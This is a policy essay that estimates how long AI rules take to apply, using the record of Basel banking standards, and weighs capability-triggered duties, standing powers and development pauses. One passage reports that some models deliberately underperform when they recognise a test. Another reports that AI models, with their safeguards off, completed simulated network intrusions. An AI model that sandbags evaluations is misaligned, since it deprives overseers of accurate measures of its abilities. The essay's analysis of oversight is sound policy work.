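Some AI developers say they want rules, which banks facing higher capital requirements rarely did. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, and its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, call for international action on the most severe risks, including AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons. They also argue that the functions AI governance needs, such as setting standards or building scientific consensus, matter more than which existing institution it resembles.

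This industry support may not save much time. Microsoft proposes starting with industry standards and building domestic and international rules on them, but standards were the part of the EU's process that ran late. A company can also sincerely favour regulation yet oppose most drafts of it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Mitchell's finding also suggests that a rule firms welcome, such as California's SB 53, may pass quickly because it requires little of them.

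Even so, the fourth premise is false as stated. AI's advantages over banking mostly shorten the time between a final text and its application, while the obstacles peculiar to AI mostly lengthen the time it takes to agree on an international text. Because these affect different stages, they do not cancel out, and an international agreement on AI could take longer to reach than a Basel accord but then apply sooner. A country that legislates alone does not have to wait for an international agreement, though it may still hesitate for fear of its competitors.

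AI rules will therefore not necessarily take as long. Similar delays are most plausible for rules that, like the slow bank standards, set technical requirements nobody yet knows how to meet, affect many firms, and involve governments that are watching one another.

### Whether a crisis speeds up regulation

Wilkinson and colleagues think the deadlock over AI may last until something goes badly wrong. They argue that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone, citing the nuclear safety agreements after Chernobyl and the bank reforms after 2008. In their account, the financial crisis led to reform because it hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it had spread, institutions able to respond already existed, and a few authorities could act quickly.

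The financial crisis clearly shortened the time the Basel Committee needed to agree on new rules. The Committee took five years to agree on Basel II, which it had proposed in fairly calm times. After the crisis, it took only one year to turn its draft of the first Basel III package into a final text.

The crisis made much less difference to how quickly the rules were then applied. The planned wait before first application was only six months shorter for Basel III than for Basel II. Japan roughly kept to the planned wait, but the EU took longer than it had with Basel II. The United States was far faster with Basel III, but its delay over Basel II came largely from a trial period that the crisis probably prolonged. Full phase-in of the common equity requirement took eight years, compared with four and a half for Basel I. Although the crisis made the rule urgent, it also gave regulators a reason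 to phase it in slowly, because weakened banks need longer to build up capital.

The first Basel III rules came quickly partly because they left hard questions for later. GlobalCapital's *The beginning of the end for Basel?* calls them "a hasty post-crisis safety net" and describes the later limits on banks' own models as the centrepiece of the new system. The Committee agreed on those limits in December 2017, more than nine years after Lehman Brothers failed, when the sense of emergency had faded. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that the opportunity for reform closes as attention moves elsewhere and interest groups regain their influence.

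The response to Chernobyl followed a similar pattern. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. It entered into force the next month. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it took effect in 1996. Agreeing to report accidents constrains a government much less than accepting obligations about how its reactors operate.

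A crisis in another field can lengthen the delay. Covid gave regulators a reason to postpone the final Basel package by a year, and the European Commission then delayed it further in the EU. The European Central Bank's supervisors had spent months warning lawmakers against this, and their chair, Andrea Enria, saw no "benefits in further delays", according to *EU's Basel III delay invites all to play for time*, a Risk.net commentary.

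A crisis does not reliably produce an agreement either. Wilkinson and colleagues use Covid as their main counter-example, because governments disputed its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. The attack led Britain to strengthen its own cyber defences, but no international institution had authority over the problem, and very little international governance followed.

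Their evidence cannot show how often crises lead to regulation, because they chose a few prominent cases. It also leaves out standards that did not follow a global disaster, such as Basel II and the travel rule for crypto firms. These show that a crisis is not strictly necessary, although neither standard had to overcome a rivalry like the one over AI.

Drafting agreements in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, could help governments reach agreement in a crisis. They give the example of a 2016 amendment that extended the ozone treaty to another group of chemicals. A US-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it. A ready text saves time in negotiation, but each country still has to write the agreement into its own law.

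The bank recapitalisations of 2009 and 2011, the main exceptions to the slow second stage, relied on existing authority over the banks. After an AI disaster, the EU's AI Office could likewise use the powers it already has over developers. A government without such powers would first have to create them, or use national-security powers designed for other purposes.

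## Turning the record into an estimate

One way to forecast how long an AI rule will take is to look up how long similar rules took, and only then consider the details of the case. Another is to list the obstacles the rule faces and guess how long each will last, but people who plan this way usually finish later than they expected.

### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished the facts about the case at hand from the record of how similar cases turned out. People rely mostly on the facts about the case, even when those are scanty and a good record exists. Someone forecasting a novel's sales thinks about the author and the plot and forgets to check how novels usually sell. This habit also produces what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite much experience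 of missing deadlines.

Estimates can be too optimistic partly because the risk of delay accumulates across stages. Suppose a bank rule has to pass through five stages, each with an independent 85% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. An official who correctly believes that each stage will probably finish on time can therefore be wrong to expect the same of the whole process. Adding a safety margin helps less than one would hope, because people adjust too little from their first estimate.

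In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

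Flyvbjerg turned the expert's answer into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a reference class of similar past cases, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and a consultancy applied this method for the British transport ministry, using the cost overruns of 172 finished road projects. Half of such projects would stay within budget if planners added 15% to the estimate, and 80% would if they added 32%.

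The forecaster can then adjust for what is special about the new case, but Kahneman and Tversky advise doing so only to the extent that similar facts have predicted results before. If a publisher's first impressions have never predicted sales, the best forecast for a manuscript the publisher loves is the average for its type.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles on the method, mostly about construction and energy. Most of the comparisons favour the method over conventional estimates, particularly early in a project. But the method added little in Iceland, where transport planners' estimates were already fairly accurate, and a study of 57 hydropower projects found that it would have rejected some good projects along with the bad ones. Critics also dispute that bias causes most overruns, and blame complexity and honest error. That dispute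 matters less for measuring lags, because the record includes delays from every cause.

### Why official dates tend to be early

Flyvbjerg gives two explanations for forecasts that are too hopeful. One is sincere optimism. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which people who want a project approved deliberately understate its cost or duration.

Bank regulators have a further reason to publish an early date. Banks struggle to fund a project without a deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes reported of the latest American proposal, and a late deadline would probably delay their preparation. A start date is therefore partly a target, and forecasters shouldn't read it as a prediction. After American regulators reworked their plans in September 2024, ORX, an association of operational-risk managers, listed a phased transition over 2025–28 in its *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, but the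 regulators issued no new proposal in 2025.

### The sample

The sample below has one row for each rule in each jurisdiction (the United States, the EU and Japan) where the dates are reasonably clear. Each lag runs from the day the text was agreed to the day the rule first applied. A plus sign marks a rule that had not applied by 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Planned lag (years) | United States | European Union | Japan |
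|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Basel II | 2.5 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Basel 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Basel III capital | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 3.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Final Basel III, main part | 4.1 | 9.0+ | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Final Basel III, market risk | 3.0 | 7.9+ | 7.9+ | 5.2 |
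| Derivatives margin | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| TLAC | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Solvency II | 2.9 | | 6.1 | |
| Banks' cryptoassets | 2.0 | 4.0+ | | |

That makes 32 rows, four of them unfinished. The final Basel III package takes up two rows because the EU postponed its market-risk rules separately. Japan's large international banks began applying both parts at the end of March 2024. The crypto travel rule is missing because most of the available figures count countries that have passed a law and don't include the date when firms had to comply.

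### Rules that have not started yet

Leaving out the four unfinished rows because their final durations are unknown would make regulation look faster than it is, since slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished on any given day. If ten rules were agreed five years ago, and five took two years while the other five will take eight, only the quick ones have finished. The average of the finished rules is two years, but the true average is five.

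Treating an unfinished rule as if it had finished today, as Koetter and colleagues did with the slowest EU countries, gives a better estimate, but it is still too low. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that the recorded time for such a patient is shorter than the true one, so standard averages don't work.

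The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each unfinished case for as long as it has been observed. Each time a rule starts, the forecaster counts the rules still waiting just before, *n*, and the rules that start then, *d*. The share that keeps waiting is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying the shares up to a given time after agreement gives the estimated share of rules still waiting at that time.

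The 11 American rows are few enough to work by hand.

| Years after agreement | Rules that start | Waiting just before | Share that keeps waiting | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Liquidity coverage ratio | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 2.5 | Basel I | 10 | 9/10 | 82% |
| 3.0 | Basel III capital, derivatives margin | 9 | 7/9 | 64% |
| 3.1 | TLAC | 7 | 6/7 | 55% |
| 3.5 | Basel 2.5 | 6 | 5/6 | 45% |
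| 6.7 | Net stable funding ratio | 4 | 3/4 | 34% |
| 9.8 | Basel II | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

Five rules are not yet binding after 3.5 years, but the table counts only four just before 6.7 years because the cryptoasset standard leaves the calculation at year four. That standard is only four years old, so it provides no evidence about later years. The two unfinished parts of the final Basel III package leave at 7.9 and 9.0 years.

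The median wait is 3.5 years, the first time at which half the rules or fewer have yet to start. The middle half runs from 3.0 years, when a quarter of the rules have started, to 9.8 years, when three quarters have. If the forecaster had dropped the three unfinished rules, the median would be 3.0 years and the middle half would run from 2.5 to 3.5 years. Dropping them shortens the median by only six months but hides nearly all of the risk of a very long delay.

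The figure of 9.8 years deserves little trust because it rests entirely on Basel II, which was delayed in the United States by a trial run that banks needed permission to leave. Without Basel II, the curve stops falling at 27%, so the sample gives no upper end for the middle half of waiting times. The middle of the curve is also uncertain. A standard formula for the error, from *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021), gives a 95% range of roughly 16% to 75% for the share still waiting after three and a half years.

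### All the rows together

The same calculation on all 32 rows gives a median of 3.1 years and a middle half of 2.5 to 6.7. Other defensible classes give different answers:

| Class | Rows | Unfinished | A quarter started by | Median | Three quarters started by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 32 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| All rows plus three emergency measures | 35 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
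| One row per rule | 12 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| United States only | 11 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Agreed before October 2014 | 19 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Agreed since October 2014 | 13 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.7 | Not reached |

The three emergency measures are the American stress test of 2009, which took about six months, the European recapitalisation of 2011, which took about seven, and Britain's buffer cut of 2020, which took effect immediately. Including them raises the estimated chance that a rule could apply within a year from zero to about 9%, but barely changes the median because there are only three. None was a new international standard, so they belong in the sample only if the forecaster is asking about something an authority could order under powers it already has.

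The largest difference is between older and newer rules. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that the Kaplan–Meier method assumes cases that enter early and late have the same prospects, which looks doubtful here. Newer rules may be slower because they are more complicated and less urgent than those written just after the financial crisis. But the 13 newer rows come from only five texts, and the same American dispute helped delay both parts of the final Basel III package.

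Shared causes of this kind affect the whole sample. Koetter and colleagues found that countries with long delays on one of the three EU banking directives tended to have long delays on the others. Keeping only one row per rule, and using the middle value where there are three jurisdictions, hardly changes the estimates. But it leaves 12 cases instead of 32, so the true margin of error is wider than any formula applied to the full sample would show.

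The method also assumes that unfinished rules have the same prospects as other rules that have waited as long. Clark and colleagues warn that it fails when the reason a case is unfinished is related to its prospects. The cryptoasset standard is unfinished in the United States because the government doesn't want it, so it will probably take longer than the average rule that has waited four years, and it may never apply.

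The record also doesn't identify abandoned rules. Every row starts from an agreed text, so proposals that failed earlier are missing, and a standard that its members quietly gave up would be counted as late. In Kahneman's story, the expert's most useful fact was that 40% of the teams never finished. No comparable figure exists for bank standards. If one in ten never applied, for example, a forecaster would have to multiply the estimated chance of a rule applying by any given date by 0.9.

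No single reference class is right. Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the one at hand but leaves fewer of them. Cantarelli and colleagues report a study of 52 projects in which matching on more features made forecasts more accurate, but the results were less reliable because they rested on fewer cases. For a new international agreement on AI that countries would have to write into their own law, three years is a reasonable starting point, and six or seven would not be surprising. A starting point nearer six or seven is more reasonable for anyone who thinks the recent Basel experience is the better guide.

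### The slippage ratio

Kahneman and Tversky suggest that when projects differ too much to compare directly, a forecaster can compare their percentage overruns. The equivalent for rules is the slippage ratio, the actual lag divided by the planned lag. The EU planned a lag of 2.9 years for Solvency II, and the actual lag was 6.1 years, a ratio of 2.1.

With the unfinished rows treated as before, the median ratio in the financial sample is 1.4, and the middle half of the ratios runs from 1.1 to 2.1. Going by this record, if the Basel Committee announced a standard to start in two years, it would take nearly three years, with a little over a one-in-four chance of taking more than four. By comparison, Cantarelli and colleagues cite average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power.

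The ratio depends on which planned start date one uses. For the main part of the final package, the EU's ratio is 1.7 against the original date, used here, but 1.4 against the revised date that the Basel Committee uses. The ratio can also understate a long delay if the planned wait was long. Japan was more than two years late on the main part of the final package and the United States was one year late on Basel III capital, but both have a ratio of 1.5.

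### The AI rules

The same method works for twelve AI rules, leaving out the Council of Europe's convention, which binds only governments. Eight of them began to apply, after 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1, 1.1 and 2.1 years. Of the other four, New York's act has not applied after one year, nor have the EU's two sets of high-risk duties after two and a half years each. Legislators replaced Colorado's original law after two years, before it applied.

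After the five quickest rules start, 58% have not started. New York then leaves the calculation at one year, and two of the remaining six rules start at 1.1 years, which lowers the share to 39%. The median is therefore 1.1 years. A quarter had started by 0.4 years, but the curve does not fall far enough to show when three quarters would. In this sample, dropping the unfinished rules would cut the median by more than half, to 0.5 years.

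The AI rules have also started closer to schedule. Of the ten whose original start date has passed, eight began on that date, so the median ratio is 1.0.

These figures are much less reliable than the financial ones. They cover only twelve rules, six of them from the EU. The oldest text dates from July 2023, so no rule could yet have a completed lag of four years. If the EU's two sets of high-risk duties are counted as one row, because one decision postponed both, the curve does reach three quarters, at 2.1 years.

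The median was about one year for the AI laws and three for the financial rules, but this doesn't show that AI regulators work three times as fast, because the AI laws had no international text to turn into domestic rules. One year is a reasonable starting point for a country legislating alone, especially on disclosure, but not for an international agreement.

Some AI laws also applied before anyone could enforce them. Measuring the time until an authority can penalise a breach, with August 2026 as the date for the EU's ban on certain AI uses, raises the median from 1.1 years to 2.1.

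### The chance that a rule arrives in time

A planner needs to know how likely a rule is to bind before an AI system can do what the rule is meant to control. Let L be the lag until the rule binds and T the time until the capability arrives, both counted from the day of agreement. The probability is then P(L < T). A median lag isn't enough to estimate it, because both L and T are uncertain.

The following numbers are invented. The lag is 2, 4, 6 or 9 years, with chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The capability arrives after 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 or 10 years, with chances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. For each arrival time, the planner multiplies the chance of that time by the chance that the rule already binds by then. The sum of these products is the chance that the rule binds before the capability arrives, provided the two times are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the chances for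 the other.

| Capability arrives after | Chance | Chance the rule already binds | Product | Same, with every lag halved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 years | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 5.5 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.38 | | 0.73 |

In this example, the rule binds before the capability arrives only 38% of the time. The average lag is 4.7 years and the average arrival time is 4.6, so comparing averages would overstate the rule's chances. Halving every lag raises the 38% to 73%, and most of the improvement comes from the case in which the capability arrives after three and a half years.

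The reference class matters here too. With the same invented arrival times, the lags of all 32 financial rows give a chance of about 0.50. The lags of the rules agreed since October 2014 give a chance between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on what happens to the rules still unfinished.

Independence is a strong assumption, because rapid progress in AI could push governments to act. If lags are halved when the capability arrives within 3.5 years and stay the same otherwise, the first two rows of the table use the halved figures and the other two use the original ones. The total is then 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.20, or 0.65. This scenario captures most of the benefit of halving every lag, because shorter lags help most when the capability arrives early.

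Rapid progress could also slow the law, by making a text obsolete before it applies or by giving a government a new reason to protect its industry. The Basel Committee reopened its cryptoasset standard partly because the market had changed. If early arrival doubled the lags instead of halving them, the chance would drop from 0.38 to 0.32. Even longer lags could not lower it much further, because the rule was already unlikely to bind in time if arrival was early.

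A planner who shortens the lags because fast progress alarms governments may be counting that effect twice, since the 2-year lag in the example may already include it. If so, short lags come mostly with early arrivals, and long lags with late ones. In the extreme case, where the shortest lags always go with the earliest arrivals, the rule takes effect before the capability arrives only if the capability takes ten years, and the chance of this falls to 0.20. Fast progress therefore improves the odds only if it makes lags shorter than the planner had already assumed, and by enough to offset the earlier arrival.

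## What the lags mean for plans tied to capability dates

Many plans for governing AI assume that a rule will be in place before AI systems can do some dangerous thing, such as break into a well-defended network or build their own successors without human help. The date by which a plan expects that ability is its capability date. The case for acting early then comes down to subtraction:

1. AI systems will have the ability by date D.
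2. A rule on it must bind before D.
3. The rule will bind a time L after governments agree on its text.
4. So governments must agree by D minus L.

### When the required date has already passed

One value for D comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if models keep improving with more computing power for another year or two. The later end of that range gives mid-2028 for D. The end of 2032 can represent a slower forecast. For L, the table uses the median lags of the AI laws (1.1 years) and the financial rules (3.1 years).

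| Capability date | Agreement needed with a lag of 1.1 years | Agreement needed with a lag of 3.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | May 2027 | May 2025 |
| End of 2032 | November 2031 | November 2029 |

As of early December 2026, one of those four dates has passed. The deadline for starting a rule passes when the time left before the capability arrives becomes shorter than the time the rule takes to bind. Mid-2028 is about 19 months away, so a rule started now that takes longer than that to bind would be too late for a capability that arrives then.

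Planning around the median is also optimistic, because half of the rules take longer. It took 6.7 years for three quarters of the financial rules to start. At that pace, a planner who wanted a three-in-four chance of a rule starting by the end of 2032 needed an agreement by about April 2026.

The subtraction does not allow time for negotiation. To meet the May 2027 date, legislators would have less than six months to agree on a text, and even the EU's AI Omnibus, which was quick, took eight months from proposal to publication. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on US federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

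A rule that misses its deadline can still be useful. The second premise holds strictly only for harm that is immediate and irreversible. If the danger grows as more people get access to a capability, a rule that binds a year late still prevents some of the harm.

The first premise is ambiguous too, because a developer has a capability before its customers do. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that companies often first use their most capable models internally, where few rules apply. A plan that counts from public release may therefore set D too late.

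### How far capability dates move

Forecasters mostly estimate capability dates by asking experts or extending a trend. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

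The best-known trend tracks the length of tasks that models can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) cited a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024.

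The institute's own estimates for hacking tasks changed even more. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. Three months later it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A revision of that size can bring D forward by as much time as a typical AI law takes to apply. Suppose a dangerous ability requires tasks 16 times longer than models could manage in November 2025, which is four doublings. At eight months per doubling, models reach that length in July 2028. At 4.7 months, they reach it in June 2027. The difference is 13 months, about as long as the median AI law takes to apply.

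The latest figures are also less precise than the earlier ones. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saturated the institute's tests. When a model solves nearly all of a test, the result shows only the minimum the model can do, just as a rule that is still unfinished shows only the minimum length of its lag.

All these revisions brought the dates closer, but the next one may not. Trends can slow, and a model can do worse against a real target than it did on a test. Amodei's forecast depends on the trend continuing, and he runs a company that sells AI models.

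The time between two test results can be compared directly with the speed of lawmaking. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The model could not then finish another of the institute's networks, but within weeks a newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

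On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run. That network has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Omnibus postponed the EU's main high-risk duties by 16 months, twice the eight months between the two reports.

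The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The duties that the EU postponed concern uses such as hiring, so an earlier date would not have restrained this ability. The comparison still shows how much a capability can change during one routine postponement.

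### Laws with a fixed start date

A fixed date gives firms a deadline to plan and budget for, and lawmakers can set an early one when the duty is simple. California, for example, allowed three months for its law on frontier developers. A fixed date makes the wait between agreement and application explicit, and lawmakers can then shorten it, but the date does not itself reduce the lag.

The main objection to a fixed date is that it builds a forecast into the law. In 2024 the EU chose August 2026 as the start date for most of its duties on high-risk AI systems. Forecasts of AI progress then moved earlier, but the EU postponed its date because the technical standards were not ready. Lawmakers set a start date based on when firms and authorities can be ready, which does not change if a capability arrives sooner than expected.

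### Duties that a capability triggers

A law can instead apply a duty to any model that crosses a stated threshold, whenever that happens. Lawmakers then don't need to know D. They still have to pass the law in advance, but once it is in force, the duty applies as soon as the capability arrives, with no further legislation or phase-in. Amodei's proposals for American legislation include such thresholds, which would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match their capability, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

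A plan tied to a capability date works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached that capability. OpenAI has its own threshold for hacking, called "Critical". A model reaches it, for example, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level.

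Lawmakers setting a legal threshold would have to decide whether a finding of "cannot rule out" triggers the duty. Requiring a regulator to prove the danger first would add a new delay. The duty would start sooner if it applied whenever the developer could not show that the model is safe, but it would then also hold back some harmless models.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals from researchers who disagree about this. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove it dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests strong enough to persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would require developers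 to provide positive evidence of safety.

For a planner worried about the lag, the second approach is better, because a randomised trial takes time to run and capabilities have been changing within months. But it requires evidence that may not exist. The British institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a strict version could amount to a ban until the science improves.

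Thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them. Mehta adds that some models can deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Tests can also go out of date. If a law had used "The Last Ones" to measure dangerous hacking ability, the test would have worked well in April 2026, but by December it would have been so easy that it could no longer rank the best models.

### The case against writing rules early

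These problems support a more general objection, that rules written before a capability exists regulate the wrong things. Amodei accepts part of it. Looking back in June 2026, he wrote that the right policies had been hard to design, even where governments were willing, because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take. Anthropic and other advocates therefore mostly asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and data collection. The Basel Committee had the same difficulty with its cryptoasset standard, which it reopened before many banks had to comply.

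The clearest test in AI is the training-compute threshold, which the EU sets at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed also use compute thresholds, but the point at which regulation would start ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000.

Any fixed limit on computation also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, and a longer lag makes this worse. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year (an invented rate), and governments agree on a limit of 10^26 operations because the models they fear require that much. If the rule applies 1.1 years later, developers can already build such a model with about 4.7 × 10^25 operations. After 3.1 years they need about 1.2 × 10^25, and after 6.7 years about 10^24. Even if applied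 exactly as written, a slow rule could miss the models it was meant to cover from the day it takes effect.

Another criticism, made by Hooker and cited by Scholefield and colleagues, is that the link between computation and ability is an observed pattern and not a law of nature. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation used after the initial training or while the model is running.

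Defenders reply that the threshold is only meant to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Computation suits that purpose because it is measurable and depends on chips from a few suppliers. The alternatives are harder to measure. For example, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and developers find it hard to predict a model's abilities before they train it.

The EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047 all let an agency update the threshold. Heim and Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months, while Miotti and Wasil propose that treaty members meet at least once a year. An agency could manage either schedule, but a legislature or a treaty conference that had to agree on each change probably could not.

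The objection is therefore strong against writing a number into a statute or treaty that only legislators or governments can change, but weaker against deciding early who may set the number, what developers must report and who may inspect them. Those decisions depend much less on how AI develops. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in 2025, before the American threshold could become obsolete.

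### Powers granted in advance

A legislature can go further and give an authority the power to act when it sees a danger, even one the law doesn't specify. The fast measures in banking relied on this kind of power, which supervisors already had over the banks in 2009.

Amodei's proposals contain two such powers. The government, or outside testers it licenses, would test frontier models and could block both their training and their release. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Parekh says Amodei modelled this arrangement on bank supervision. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

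Regulators that already have standing powers when a danger is discovered can act without waiting for a new law to be passed and phased in. Creating those powers still takes time. The European Commission waited two years for its powers over developers of general-purpose models, then began using them within weeks. Standing powers therefore suit a planner who is unsure of D but thinks it is at least two or three years away. The United States has hardly begun to create them. Mehta notes that neither the bureau that runs export controls nor the federal centre that tests AI models has a mandate to demand reports of AI incidents or punish companies for them.

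An authority may also decline to use its powers, as bank supervisors mostly did over poor risk data, or it may misuse them. Mehta warns that an agency with broad access to AI companies could use safety reports for surveillance, demand hidden access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta suggests limits on how officials may use the data, review by courts and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the powers. However, an expiry date would also let a government that dislikes the rules end them by doing nothing.

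### Buffers that adjust in weeks

Mehta's own proposal combines thresholds with standing powers and borrows its design from Basel III. Developers would have to take more precautions as their models became riskier, just as banks need more capital for riskier assets. These could include more testing, outside audits, tighter network isolation and limits on how fast a company deploys a model. The scheme would first cover models that companies use internally.

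Three measures would set the level. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do by multiplying its training computation by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor reflects how independently the model can act, and the other reflects how many systems and users it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an independence factor of 0.8 and a reach factor of 0.25, would score 2 × 10^25. If the developer connects it to more systems and the reach factor rises to 0.5, the score doubles without any new training. A threshold based only on training computation would not reflect that change.

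The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with an ordinary user's access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

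Regulators would update the requirements over weeks to a few quarters, the period that Mehta estimates would match the speed of AI progress. They would tighten the requirements when the leading companies' models were advancing unusually fast and relax them in calmer periods. A dangerous test result could trigger tighter controls immediately.

This would remove the delay of amending a rule every time the technology changes. Banking's closest equivalent, the countercyclical buffer, takes effect quickly only when authorities loosen it, whereas AI rules need to tighten quickly. Quick tightening seems feasible for some controls, because a developer can disconnect a model from a network much faster than a bank can raise capital. It seems less so for audits, which depend on having enough qualified auditors.

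Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. A bank's capital can be calculated from its accounts, but no accounting rule defines how capable or safe a model is. Investors do not constantly reprice an AI company's safety as they do a bank's debt, and no central bank can step in if the buffers fail. Companies would also have an incentive to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did with their risk weights. The proposal is a design for a voluntary pilot and is so far untested. Its fast adjustments could begin only if companies volunteered or after a legislature made the scheme compulsory, which is the slow part.

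### Slowing development until the rules catch up

The plans so far are meant to shorten L. The alternative is to move D. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Its November sequel proposed legislation but rejected stopping or pausing development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

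The most specific proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day Amodei published the proposal, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each further step.

If a developer is four model generations away from a dangerous ability and has to wait 60 to 90 days after each one, the waits would add roughly eight to twelve months. That is almost as long as the median AI law takes to apply, but only about a third of the median for financial rules. The time gained would be less in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

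Competitors limit the gain further. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If the American companies stopped and the Chinese ones continued at their old pace, the world would reach the capability at most a year later. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download were closer to the frontier in hacking than in 2025, when they trailed by six to ten months, though its finding did not cover the latest jump in capability. Chinese developers might also slow down if they rely on copying American advances, but nobody knows by how much. These limits are a good reason to want an international agreement, although that kind of rule takes the longest to arrange.

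A compulsory wait is a rule too, with its own lag. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

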